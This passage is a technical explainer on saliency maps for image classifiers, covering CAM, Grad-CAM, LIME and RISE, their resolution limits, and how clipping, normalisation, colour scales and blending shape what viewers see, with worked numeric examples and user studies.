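Both steps are sums, so their order can be swapped:

f(x) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. One responds to fur and has the values 4 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. The other responds to wheels and has a 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for the class "dog" are 2 for fur and −1 for wheels, M is 8 and 4 in the top row and 0 and −4 in the bottom row. The average of M is 2. This equals the class score, which is the weighted sum of the feature maps' averages, 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2.

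Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, note that CAM satisfies completeness. But CAM divides the class score among the cells of the last layer, not among pixels.

CAM only works on networks that end in these two steps. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of existing classifiers and train them further, which usually cost some accuracy. For VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the share of wrong first guesses rose from 30.38% to 33.40%, according to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Their own method leaves the network as it is and gets the channel weights, one for each feature map, from the gradient:

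αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

To compute a Grad-CAM map, the program runs the network forwards and then backpropagates from the raw class score, as for a pixel gradient, but stops at the last convolutional layer. It averages the derivatives over each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell, and sets negative sums to 0. In a network built for CAM, every derivative equals wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except for a constant factor and the negative values set to 0.

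Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they want only the features that raise the class score, and they expect features that lower it to belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. In the example, the step changes the bottom right cell from −4 to 0. That cell contains wheels and counted against "dog", but it now looks the same as the empty cell beside it. The average of the map also rises to 3, so it no longer matches the class score.

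### Where the smooth edges come from

Several methods can enlarge the 2 × 2 map from the example to 4 × 4 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each score into all the pixels of its cell. Bilinear interpolation, which Selvaraju and colleagues use, places each score at the centre of its cell and gives every pixel an average of the nearest scores, weighted towards the closer ones. Under a common convention, the pixels of the top row get 8, then ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7, then ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4 = 5, then 4. Applying the same rule from top to bottom fills in the other rows.

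| Row of pixels | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 8, 7, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 6, 5.25, 3.75, 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1.75, 1.25, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two versions contain the same information but look very different. The nearest-neighbour map has visible blocks, while the bilinear map has a peak at the top left that fades gradually. The fading comes entirely from the averaging rule, which would produce an equally smooth slope from any four numbers. So when a Grad-CAM picture shows a soft glow centred on a dog's head, the gradual decline towards the neck comes from the enlargement, not the network.

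In ResNet, another common family of classifiers, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells, so interpolation generates 99.9% of the values in a map of 224 × 224 pixels (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, *CAMERAS*, 2021).

### Which pixels a cell stands for

Enlargement also treats a cell's score as belonging to the pixels directly underneath it, although the cell depends on its whole receptive field, the much wider region of the input that can influence it. A 3 × 3 filter covers an area three pixels across, and a second one on top of it extends this to five. Each time the network halves the grid's resolution, later filters widen the field twice as fast. In VGG-16, a central cell of the 14 × 14 grid has a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels, but the enlarged map assigns the cell's score to 16 × 16 pixels, less than a hundredth of that area.

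*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) cites earlier measurements in which the influence of pixels followed a bell-shaped curve, strongest in the middle of a cell's receptive field. This makes the assumption a reasonable approximation for many networks. The paper proposes enlarging maps with the same curve, so that each cell spreads its score over the wider region that affected it. Under bilinear interpolation, a pixel's value depends only on the nearest cells.

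The approximation can still fail badly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that positions in a feature map need not correspond simply to positions in the image. Its example is DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels at regular intervals. CAM produces a checkerboard on this network even when the object is in one place.

A network could also move information sideways. A filter can copy the value of the cell on its left, which shifts a pattern one cell to the right. If the last layer did this, a 7 × 7 map would mark a spot 32 pixels to the right of the dog's ear. The prediction would hardly change, because global average pooling ignores a value's position in the grid. Training on class labels alone therefore does little to keep patterns exactly in place.

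Several methods try to produce finer maps. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet to raise its last grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The share of images in which none of its five predictions had both the right class and the right location fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, but the share in which its top prediction had the wrong class rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines the enlarged late maps with feature maps from earlier layers, which have more cells. Jalwana and colleagues feed the network larger and larger copies of the photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels wide, and average the resulting feature maps and gradients, leaving out any copy that changes the predicted class. More of the detail then comes from the network, but the network may respond differently to enlarged photographs than to the original.

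*F-CAM* (2021) instead trains an extra component to enlarge the map, and encourages it to treat neighbouring pixels of similar colour alike. The maps follow the outlines of objects more closely. However, the sharp outlines come partly from the colours in the photograph, so they are weak evidence that the classifier used the objects' outlines. Jalwana and colleagues make the same objection to sharpening maps with outside information.

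### Patches, superpixels and masks

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a token. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels divide a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid. In each layer, every token can take in information from all the others, so by the last layer each patch's token may contain information from anywhere in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it unclear whether the assumption behind CAM holds for transformers, because shifting the image does not simply shift their features along with it.

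This is more serious when a method scores the tokens of the last layer, because that also requires assuming that each token still describes its own patch. If someone instead covers a patch of the photograph and runs the transformer again, the drop in the class score is clearly due to covering those 256 pixels.

*FeatUp* (2024) uses a trained component to enlarge a transformer's last-layer features from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before computing the class activation map, instead of enlarging the finished map. In a test on 2,000 photographs, the new maps were better at picking out regions whose removal changed the prediction. The added detail is useful by that measure, but it comes from a component that isn't part of the classifier.

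*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for any kind of classifier that uses irregular regions instead of squares. A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The program greys out random sets of superpixels and records the class probability for each altered image. It then fits a linear model with one input per superpixel, 1 for visible and 0 for grey, and gives more weight to altered images that are close to the original. Each superpixel's score is its fitted coefficient. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes how all the pixels in a superpixel get the same score. It used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images.

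A LIME map has crisp edges that often follow the object, but they come from a segmentation algorithm that runs before the classifier processes any altered images. Using superpixels as the units also limits what the map can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone isn't confined to particular superpixels, so hiding them singly or in groups cannot explain the prediction.

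Large units can also hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Earlier research had shown that networks trained on these documents often rely on small identification codes printed on the pages. Telnoff and colleagues compared ordinary superpixels with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. LIME with text boxes gave the code the highest score in 15 of the 60 documents. With SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. They suggest that the superpixels merged the code with the background around it, which diluted its score.

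Their broader measurements are harder to interpret. Because LIME hides random sets of regions, its scores differ from run to run. The ranking of regions was more stable with text boxes than with SLIC (an average correlation of 0.93 between runs, against 0.79), but a plain 4 × 4 grid was the most stable, at 0.98. The grid is not fitted to the text, so part of the stability must come from having few regions to score. The text boxes did best when the researchers uncovered regions in order of importance and measured how quickly the class probability rose. Yet adding the rest of the page as one more region lowered this result from 0.76 to 0.18, so matching the regions to the text was not enough for a good map.

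In occlusion, a grey square of 64 × 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction. The resulting map has 441 scores, each measuring the effect of hiding 4,096 pixels together.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), hides many parts of the image at once. It draws a random grid of 7 × 7 zeros and ones, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation to slightly more than the size of the image, and cuts out a piece of the right size at a random offset. The result is a mask M with values between 0 and 1 that darkens some parts of the photograph and leaves others visible. After running the network on N masked photographs, the program computes a score for each pixel p:

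S(p) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σₙ f(x ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙ(p)

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, f is the class probability and E[M] is the average mask value, about 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the score is the average class probability when the pixel is visible, if we ignore the intermediate mask values that enlargement creates. A pixel with no effect would therefore ideally get the average class probability over all masks, not 0.

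Petsiuk and colleagues used such coarse masks because masking pixels independently can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the content, and because there are far too many possible pixel-level masks to sample well. Random offsets prevent the map from having just 49 blocks, but the masks still cannot isolate details much smaller than a cell. Even with 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues found some of the maps noisy. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, observed that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave stable but imprecise maps, and that grids with more than 12 gave noisy ones unless he used over 10,000 masks.

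### What coarse maps do well, and a fairer comparison

Coarse maps tend to show a few connected regions, which are far easier to read than thousands of scattered dots. They also often differ clearly between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient, gave almost the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM's map for each animal covered only that animal. Grad-CAM's maps were similar to those made by covering parts of the image but took far less computation. In a photograph of sheep used by Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. A map of 49 cells may be enough to show which animal the network mistook for a cow.

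These maps lack fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM easily locates the cat in an example image, but its map is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat". They therefore multiply the enlarged map by the map from guided backpropagation, which highlights the cat's stripes.

Comparisons between coarse and pixel-level maps are often unfair, however. Grad-CAM is usually computed at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short final part of the network, while a pixel gradient covers every layer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested how much this matters by computing maps with eleven methods at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of two classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. They enlarged the coarse maps bilinearly.

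One study arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 montage and measured what share of a map's positive scores fell on the photograph of the class in question. A map with the same score everywhere would get 25%. When computed at the input pixels, the gradient-based methods did poorly, with positive scores almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. But at the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did very poorly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over these two methods therefore comes from the fact that people normally use it at the last layer.

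Attribution outside the correct photograph is not always an error in this test. If the montage contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may raise the class score for the other breed. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which they knew what could affect the output. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classification step. Each class score then depended on only one photograph, so any attribution to the other three was certainly wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class whether or not it affected the score.

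Gradient-based methods passed almost perfectly at all layers, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is 0. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the class score. It averages the derivatives over the whole grid to get one weight per feature map, so a feature that matters in one corner gets the same weight everywhere else. Layer-CAM, a variant that keeps a separate weight for each cell, avoided this error. Covering parts of the image also worked well, but RISE gave noisy maps for about half the montages. However, Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks for RISE, a quarter of the number Petsiuk and colleagues had used for a similar network.

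The two tests measure different things. Pixel gradients did well in the disconnected version largely because the setup guaranteed the zeros, so their success there does not show that their scores inside the correct photograph are right. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot check those scores.

They also tried blurring the pixel-level maps. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and smoothed with a window 257 pixels wide located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the correlation between the two methods' performance across montages from 0.34 to 0.80. For gradient × input, blurring helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. They suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside a network around zero and can thereby scramble the signs of the scores. When they added it to VGG11, blurring no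 longer helped gradient × input there either.

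## How the scores are drawn and laid over the input

A program has to turn attribution scores into colours before a person can view them as an image. It usually merges the scores for the three colour channels, keeps or drops the signs, cuts off extreme values and rescales the rest. It may then smooth the map or apply a threshold. Finally, it gives each score a colour and combines the colours with the photograph. Nearly every step discards information, so two people can start from the same scores and produce pictures that suggest different conclusions.

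Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that a distorted picture can undermine the careful mathematical justification behind an attribution method. They follow Edward Tufte's rule for statistical graphics that a drawing should match the proportions of the numbers, so a pixel with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. They concede that nobody can achieve this exactly, because people do not perceive brightness linearly.

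### Merging the colour channels

Suppose the red, green and blue values of a pixel have the scores r = 0.6, g = −0.5 and b = 0. The pixel's score is 0.1 if we add them (r + g + b), 0.6 if we take the largest magnitude (max(|r|, |g|, |b|)), and 1.1 if we add the magnitudes (|r| + |g| + |b|). The table compares this pixel with two others.

| Channel scores | Sum | Largest magnitude | Sum of magnitudes |
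|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The choice of rule can change which pixel looks most important. Taking the largest magnitude ranks (0.6, −0.5, 0) above (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), while the other two rules rank it below. Summing also gives (0.6, −0.5, 0) the same score as (0.1, 0, 0), although the network responds much more strongly to the first pixel's colour.

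If the scores are derivatives, each rule gives the effect of a different small change to the pixel. The sum is how fast the class score changes when all three colour values rise together, brightening the pixel. The largest magnitude is the fastest the class score can change when only one colour value is adjusted. The sum of magnitudes is the fastest it can change when each colour value may move up or down by the same small amount.

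If the scores are contributions, only summing them across a pixel's color channels preserves completeness. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post that introduces integrated gradients, lists completeness first among the method's properties but sums the magnitudes of the scores for its pictures. In those pictures, a pixel whose red and green contributions nearly cancel can look as important as one that raised the class score a lot.

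### Keeping or dropping the sign

A map can show each merged score s with its sign, as its magnitude |s|, or as max(0, s), which sets negative scores to 0. In the 2 × 2 example, the integrated gradients from a white baseline were (−0.4, −0.5, −0.4, 1). Taking magnitudes gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 1), which hides that the first three pixels counted against the class. Keeping only positive scores gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which makes those pixels look as if they had no effect.

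Sundararajan and colleagues consider it dangerous to ignore the sign of the scores, because maps from two very different networks can then look similar. They draw positive scores in green and negative ones in red, but found that the negative scores are often redundant. Many lie right next to positive scores along the same edge in the photograph, probably because the network detects edges and the two sides of an edge get opposite signs. In their main example, a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat", all the negative scores were of this kind. Occasionally, a whole object or part of one has negative scores and counts against the class, and viewers should see that. Since nobody can tell beforehand which kind a map contains, they recommend showing experts both signs first and hiding the negative scores only if they are mostly redundant.

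Their green and red drawings rescale the positive and negative scores separately. This shows the sign of each score but makes it hard to compare the strength of positive and negative scores. If a map's highest score is 1 and its lowest is −0.01, both pixels get the full strength of their colours, although one score is a hundred times larger in magnitude.

### Cutting off extreme values

The simplest way to draw the scores in proportion is to multiply them all by the same factor so that the largest magnitude becomes 255, the maximum brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the positive integrated gradients of the fireboat photograph. The resulting picture showed water jets on the left but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a drawing of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held just 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude.

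The rest of the attribution was there but too dark to see, because a few pixels had very high scores and a very large number had low ones that added up to most of the total. Across 63 images, about 150,000 of the million pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image would have to be visible to show 80% of the attribution magnitude. This was true of integrated gradients, gradient × input and guided backpropagation.

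In the fireboat example, the highest-scoring pixels that together account for 75% of the positive attribution include some with scores only about 1/25 of the maximum. If the highest-scoring pixel has a brightness of 255, a pixel with 1/25 of its score has a brightness of about 10, which looks black on a screen.

Clipping reduces the gap by replacing every score above some limit q with the limit itself:

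s′ = min(s, q)

When Sundararajan and colleagues set q to the 99th percentile of the scores, the ratio fell from 25 to 5, and the last pixel needed for 75% became visible, with a brightness of about 50. Since the ratio fell by a factor of five, the limit was about a fifth of the highest score, so pixels above it whose scores differed by up to a factor of five now have the same brightness. This affects only 1% of the pixels, but they are the ones with the highest scores.

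A percentile limit is calculated separately for each map, so about 1% of the pixels always get the full colour. A clipped map therefore has bright areas even if no pixel had much effect on the class score.

### Rescaling each map to its own maximum

After clipping, a program usually divides the scores by the largest one left, so that they run from 0 to 1:

t = s / max(s)

Dividing every score by the largest one preserves the proportions within the map but loses its overall strength. The integrated gradients of the 2 × 2 example with a black baseline were (0.838, 0.262, 0.1, 0), and dividing by 0.838 gives about (1, 0.31, 0.12, 0). A map ten times weaker, (0.0838, 0.0262, 0.01, 0), gives the same four values and so the same picture.

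The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives a real example, also using a photograph labelled "fireboat". The post shows gradient maps for versions of the photograph that darken in steps from full brightness to black. The boat and its water jets stand out in the maps of the dark versions, and the area around the boat becomes more prominent in the maps of the brighter ones. Above about 20% of full brightness, the class probability hardly changes, so the gradients are tiny. The post explains that it normalised each map separately, and that otherwise the maps of the brightest versions would look nearly black.

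The post also shows the gradient × input scores for the photograph at full brightness. The probability of "fireboat" was 0.999961, but the scores added up to only 0.000046. The drawing still had bright pixels, many of them below a bridge that seemed to have nothing to do with the prediction. A viewer cannot tell from the brightness that these scores account for almost none of the probability.

To compare maps, one can divide them all by the same maximum, so that weak maps look dark. This works only if the maps come from the same computation and explain the same type of class score.

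Another common rule subtracts the lowest score first:

t = (s − min(s)) / (max(s) − min(s))

This rescaling also loses the position of zero. For the example's scores from a white baseline, (−0.4, −0.5, −0.4, 1), a score of 0 would become 0.33. In a map with no negative scores, the lowest score becomes 0 even if it was large. A map whose scores run from 0.9 to 1 would therefore show the same contrast as one whose scores run from 0 to 1.

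### Smoothing, cleaning and thresholds

Pixel-level maps often look like scattered dots. A program can smooth them by replacing every score with a weighted average of the scores around it. This loses fine detail, and the result depends on whether the program drops the signs first. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on either side of an edge have scores of 1 and −1. Averaging them gives 0, so the edge disappears. If the program drops the signs first, the average is 1 and the edge is bright.

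Sundararajan and colleagues use two standard operations from image processing instead. Closing fills small holes, and opening removes small isolated spots. In a row of 16 pixels where 1 marks a high score, they could work like this:

| Step | Row of pixels |
|---|---|
| Before | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After closing | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After opening | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

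The result is a single stretch of seven pixels, which includes one that did not have a high score and leaves out one that did. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning the map makes it less faithful when the network relies on a texture that looks like noise. They suggest letting users adjust the cleaning as a separate setting.

A threshold goes further and reduces the map to a mask, with 1 for scores above the threshold and 0 for the others. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, treat clipping and thresholding as versions of one rule. For scores t that already run from 0 to 1, the rule has a lower limit p₀ and an upper limit p₁:

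- if t ≤ p₀, the drawn value is 0;
- if t lies between the limits, the drawn value is (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀);
- if t > p₁, the drawn value is 1.

With limits of 0 and 1, the rule leaves the scores unchanged. With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.6, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.25, and every score above 0.6 gets the full colour. When both limits are 0.5, the result is a mask, so a score of 0.51 looks the same as a score of 1.

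### Choosing a colour scale

A colour scale assigns a colour to each value between 0 and 1. Attribution maps traditionally use a rainbow scale, most often jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) used a rainbow scale for maps of how such models answer questions about charts. They note that rainbow scales are controversial but kept one because it is the current norm for these maps.

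The main objection to a rainbow scale such as jet is that its lightness does not rise steadily with the score. In CIELAB, a colour system designed to match human perception, lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Jet's dark blue has a lightness of about 13, pure blue 32, cyan 91, yellow 97, red 53 and dark red 25. Yellow therefore looks brightest although it stands for a middling to high score, and in a black-and-white print the highest scores are darker than the fairly low scores shown in pure blue. Some equal steps in score also look much larger than others, which can make viewers see boundaries that are not in the scores.

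*Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan et al., 2026) summarises the evidence that rainbow colour scales mislead viewers. In controlled experiments with medical images, the scales' uneven lightness led people to miss signs of disease. In an eye-tracking study on diagnosing narrowed arteries, scales with more even steps substantially reduced misjudgements. Such scales are now common in scientific software, and one of them, viridis, is the default in much scientific Python software.

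These studies are about scientific images in general, whereas an attribution map is usually blended with a photograph that has its own light and dark areas. A scale with perfectly even lightness will therefore still look uneven in the final picture. A strong hue may be easier to see against a grey photograph than a difference in lightness. This is a possible argument for the rainbow scale, though it doesn't explain why the scale should be darker at the top than in the middle.

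Duan and colleagues also argue that the quality of a colour scale depends on the data. They start from a scale's perceptual speed, which is the perceived difference between two colours divided by the difference between the values they represent. Earlier measures averaged this speed over the whole scale. But if most values fall within a narrow range, only the speed in that range matters for most of the picture. When Duan and colleagues accounted for the distribution of values, their ranking of scales changed a good deal for two skewed datasets, a synthetic pattern and real temperature measurements.

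They did not test attribution maps, whose scores are also skewed. In the unclipped fireboat drawing, the pixels holding the last quarter of the positive attribution all scored below 4% of the maximum. They therefore share the lowest 4% of any colour scale, where even a well-designed one has only a few distinguishable colours. Clipping would help distinguish these pixels more than changing from jet to viridis would. Another remedy, histogram equalisation, assigns about the same number of pixels to each colour, so a pixel's colour shows its rank among the scores but not the proportions between them.

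Signed scores need a diverging scale, which has a neutral colour in the middle and two different hues at the ends. One widely used example runs from a cool blue to a warm red. The neutral colour must stand for zero, so the scale has to extend equally far in both directions. If m is the largest magnitude in the map, a program can use

t = 0.5 + s / (2m)

For the scores (−0.4, −0.5, −0.4, 1), m is 1 and the values are (0.3, 0.25, 0.3, 1). A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and gets the neutral colour. With the rule that subtracts the lowest score, 0 would become 0.33, which is a shade of blue on the same scale, so a pixel with no effect on the class score would look like evidence against the class.

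### Blending the map with the photograph

The usual way to combine the map and the photograph is to mix their colours at every pixel. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, write the rule that most implementations follow, citing the software library pytorch-grad-cam as an example:

overlay = colour × β + image × (1 − β)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the map shows in the overlay. Suppose the photograph has a grey pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the score's colour is pure red, (1, 0, 0), and β is 0.5. The red value of the overlay is 1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the green and blue values are 0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the pixel becomes (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). The program then divides every value in the picture by the largest one. If that is 0.8, the pixel ends up as (0.875, 0.25, 0.25).

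Before this last division, blending multiplies the contrast of the photograph by 1 − β. With a β of 0.5, two grey pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by only 0.1 after blending if their scores have the same colour. On a rainbow scale, even a score of 0 has a colour, so blending turns the unimportant parts of the photograph blue. A program can avoid this by increasing β with the score, which leaves the photograph unchanged wherever the score is 0, but low scores are then hard to see.

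The colours of the photograph can also be mistaken for those of the map. With a β of 0.5, jet's dark red, (0.5, 0, 0), over a pink pixel of (0.9, 0.4, 0.4) gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), the same result as pure red over grey, although dark red stands for a higher score. Sundararajan and colleagues convert the photograph to grey before adding the map, so that all the colour comes from the map. This removes colours that the viewer may need to judge what the map shows. The problem is worse for charts like those that Dong and Crisan studied, where the colours often stand for data.

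### Scaling the colour by strength

Norrenbrock and colleagues propose changing the usual rule so that weak maps look weak. Their network classifies an image using a small set of features, each meant to detect something a person could name, such as a bird's red eye. Each class depends on only a few of these features. The team draws a separate map for each feature rather than one for the whole class score.

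One test image shows a bronzed cowbird whose pale red eye is barely visible, so the feature for red eyes is almost inactive. The feature's map still has a highest value somewhere, and the usual rule of dividing by that value would give that spot the full colour. The viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had detected a red eye.

Their rule multiplies the rescaled map by a measure of how active the feature is:

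t = (M / max(M)) × min(f / μ, 1)

M is the feature's map, f is the feature's activation for this image, and μ is its average activation over the training images where it is active. If f is a tenth of μ, the highest value in the map is 0.1 and gets a faint colour. If f is at least μ, the map looks the same as under the usual rule. The viewer can therefore tell weak activations from normal ones, but not normal ones from exceptionally strong ones.

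The reference value μ is meaningful because these features divide clearly into active and inactive ones. On a set of bird photographs, the network scored 99.9 out of 100 on a measure of this separation. Ordinary class scores do not divide this way, so an ordinary map would need a different reference, perhaps the typical maximum of maps for the same class. Norrenbrock and colleagues did no research with human subjects, so we do not know whether viewers interpret the faint colours correctly. But their rule addresses a defect of rescaling, and it needs only one number per feature from the training images.

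### Multiplication, contours and separate pictures

Instead of adding colours, a program can multiply the photograph by the map:

picture = image × t

Multiplying each pixel of the photograph by its score keeps the colours of the important parts and darkens the rest. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog uses this method. It needs no colour scale, and the viewer can immediately recognise the highlighted object. But the brightness of the result depends on both the score and the photograph, so the black back of a penguin would remain black whatever its score. A dark pixel with a value of 0.05 and the highest possible score of 1 has a brightness of 0.05. A bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a score of 0.05 has a brightness of 0.045, so the two look nearly the same.

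Contour lines leave most of the photograph uncovered but don't show how the scores vary between them. Each line connects points with the same score, like the lines on a hiking map. Zhao and colleagues draw five levels, evenly spaced from a chosen minimum to the highest score, and colour the lines by level. Contours suit smooth, enlarged maps better than pixel-level maps, where scores that jump from pixel to pixel would produce many tiny loops.

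Sundararajan and colleagues draw simpler outlines. They set every score still above 0 after clipping and cleaning to 1, group the connected pixels into regions, and add up the attribution inside each region. They keep the regions with the highest totals and draw only their borders. The photograph stays visible in full colour, but the viewer can't see how scores vary inside a border or how many regions were left out.

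Showing the photograph and the map side by side preserves both completely, but the viewer has to match positions by eye. This is easy for a large blob on a dog's head and hard for a spot a few pixels wide. On an interactive display, the viewer can instead switch between the two pictures with a click, an option Sundararajan and colleagues mention.

### What doctors preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their drawings on a network trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. For one photograph of a severe case, the unclipped drawing left out many of the small bleeds and swollen blood vessels that doctors use for the diagnosis, while the clipped drawing showed them. Both ophthalmologists who assessed this photograph preferred the clipped drawing.

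The full results were different, with doctors choosing an unclipped drawing about twice as often as a clipped one. Five ophthalmologists took part, and two of them independently judged each image. They first graded the disease from the photograph alone. Then they saw two drawings of the same integrated gradients side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. For 87 images, one drawing was unclipped, and the other capped scores at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to 0.

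According to the doctors, unclipped drawings more often missed important features, while clipped drawings more often highlighted irrelevant ones. Missed features explained most of the cases in which a doctor chose the clipped drawing. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive and that users should be able to adjust it with a slider. Their limit was lower than in the fireboat example, giving the full colour to 5% of the pixels instead of 1%. The result is therefore evidence only against this amount of clipping.

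For 51 images, the doctors compared the clipped drawing with outlines made from it, and they preferred the outlines about 2 to 1. They found the outlines clearer, even though the outlines missed features more often, perhaps because the cleaning step had removed small ones. In 31 of the 36 judgements that favoured the clipped drawing, the doctor said the outlines had missed something important. The study did not directly compare outlines with unclipped drawings.

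The study also measured preference, not whether the drawings led to better diagnoses. With only five doctors, a few personal tastes could have a large effect, and the error bars treat all judgements as independent even though each doctor made many. A feature that is irrelevant to a doctor may also have been important to the network. In one clipped drawing, a notch at the edge of the photograph had high scores. The notch is not a sign of disease, but Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that some makes of camera may have produced more photographs of certain kinds of cases, and that the network learned to use the notch. A doctor might count it as clutter even though a developer looking for shortcuts would want to see it.

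### Masks, contours and heatmaps compared

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 90 people, 49 of them recruited online and 41 college students. Participants judged whether a Grad-CAM attribution map matched an object in a photograph. One group of 30 saw the maps as masks, another as contours, and a third as heatmaps colored from dark red to bright yellow.

Each person completed 60 trials. In each, they saw nine versions of the same map, drawn with different limits or thresholds, and selected all those that captured the object well. The number selected, from 0 to 9, measured how readily they accepted the map. The experiment used ambiguous maps, which covered too much, covered too little or only partly overlapped the object, because how a map is drawn should hardly matter when it fits the object perfectly or not at all.

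Zhao and colleagues measured the actual fit by dividing the area shared by the map and the object by the total area the two covered, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. The kind of drawing had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how strongly people responded to a better fit. Each 0.1 increase in fit came with about 0.85 more accepted versions for contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, though people reported more mental effort with contours (5.6, against 4.97 for heatmaps).

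Masks did worse than heatmaps because they reduced gradual differences to a yes or no, as a map of a polar bear shows. The map had two bright areas, on the upper and lower body, with a darker gap at the waist. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, apparently overlooking the gap and the dimmer regions around the bear. Another accepted only three of the masks, in which the two parts of the body looked disconnected.

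People also accepted more versions when maps were too large (3.59 on average) than when they were too small (2.41). For maps that were too large, the average was 4.24 with contours and 3.90 with heatmaps but 2.63 with masks, presumably because contours and heatmaps let viewers discount the weaker areas outside the object.

The experiment shows that the drawing can change whether people judge a map to fall on an object, even when the scores stay the same. It doesn't show that heatmaps or contours help people understand a network, because a map that falls on the object is plausible but not necessarily faithful. The threshold that participants accepted most was low for maps that were too small and high for maps that were too large, since a high threshold shrinks the marked area. Someone who adjusts the threshold for every photograph until the picture looks right can therefore make many imperfect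 maps seem to fit the object. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against optimising drawings in this way, because it would encourage confirmation bias and hide cases in which the network reasons differently from a person. Using the same settings for all images, chosen before seeing the results, avoids most of this problem.

### What a caption has to state

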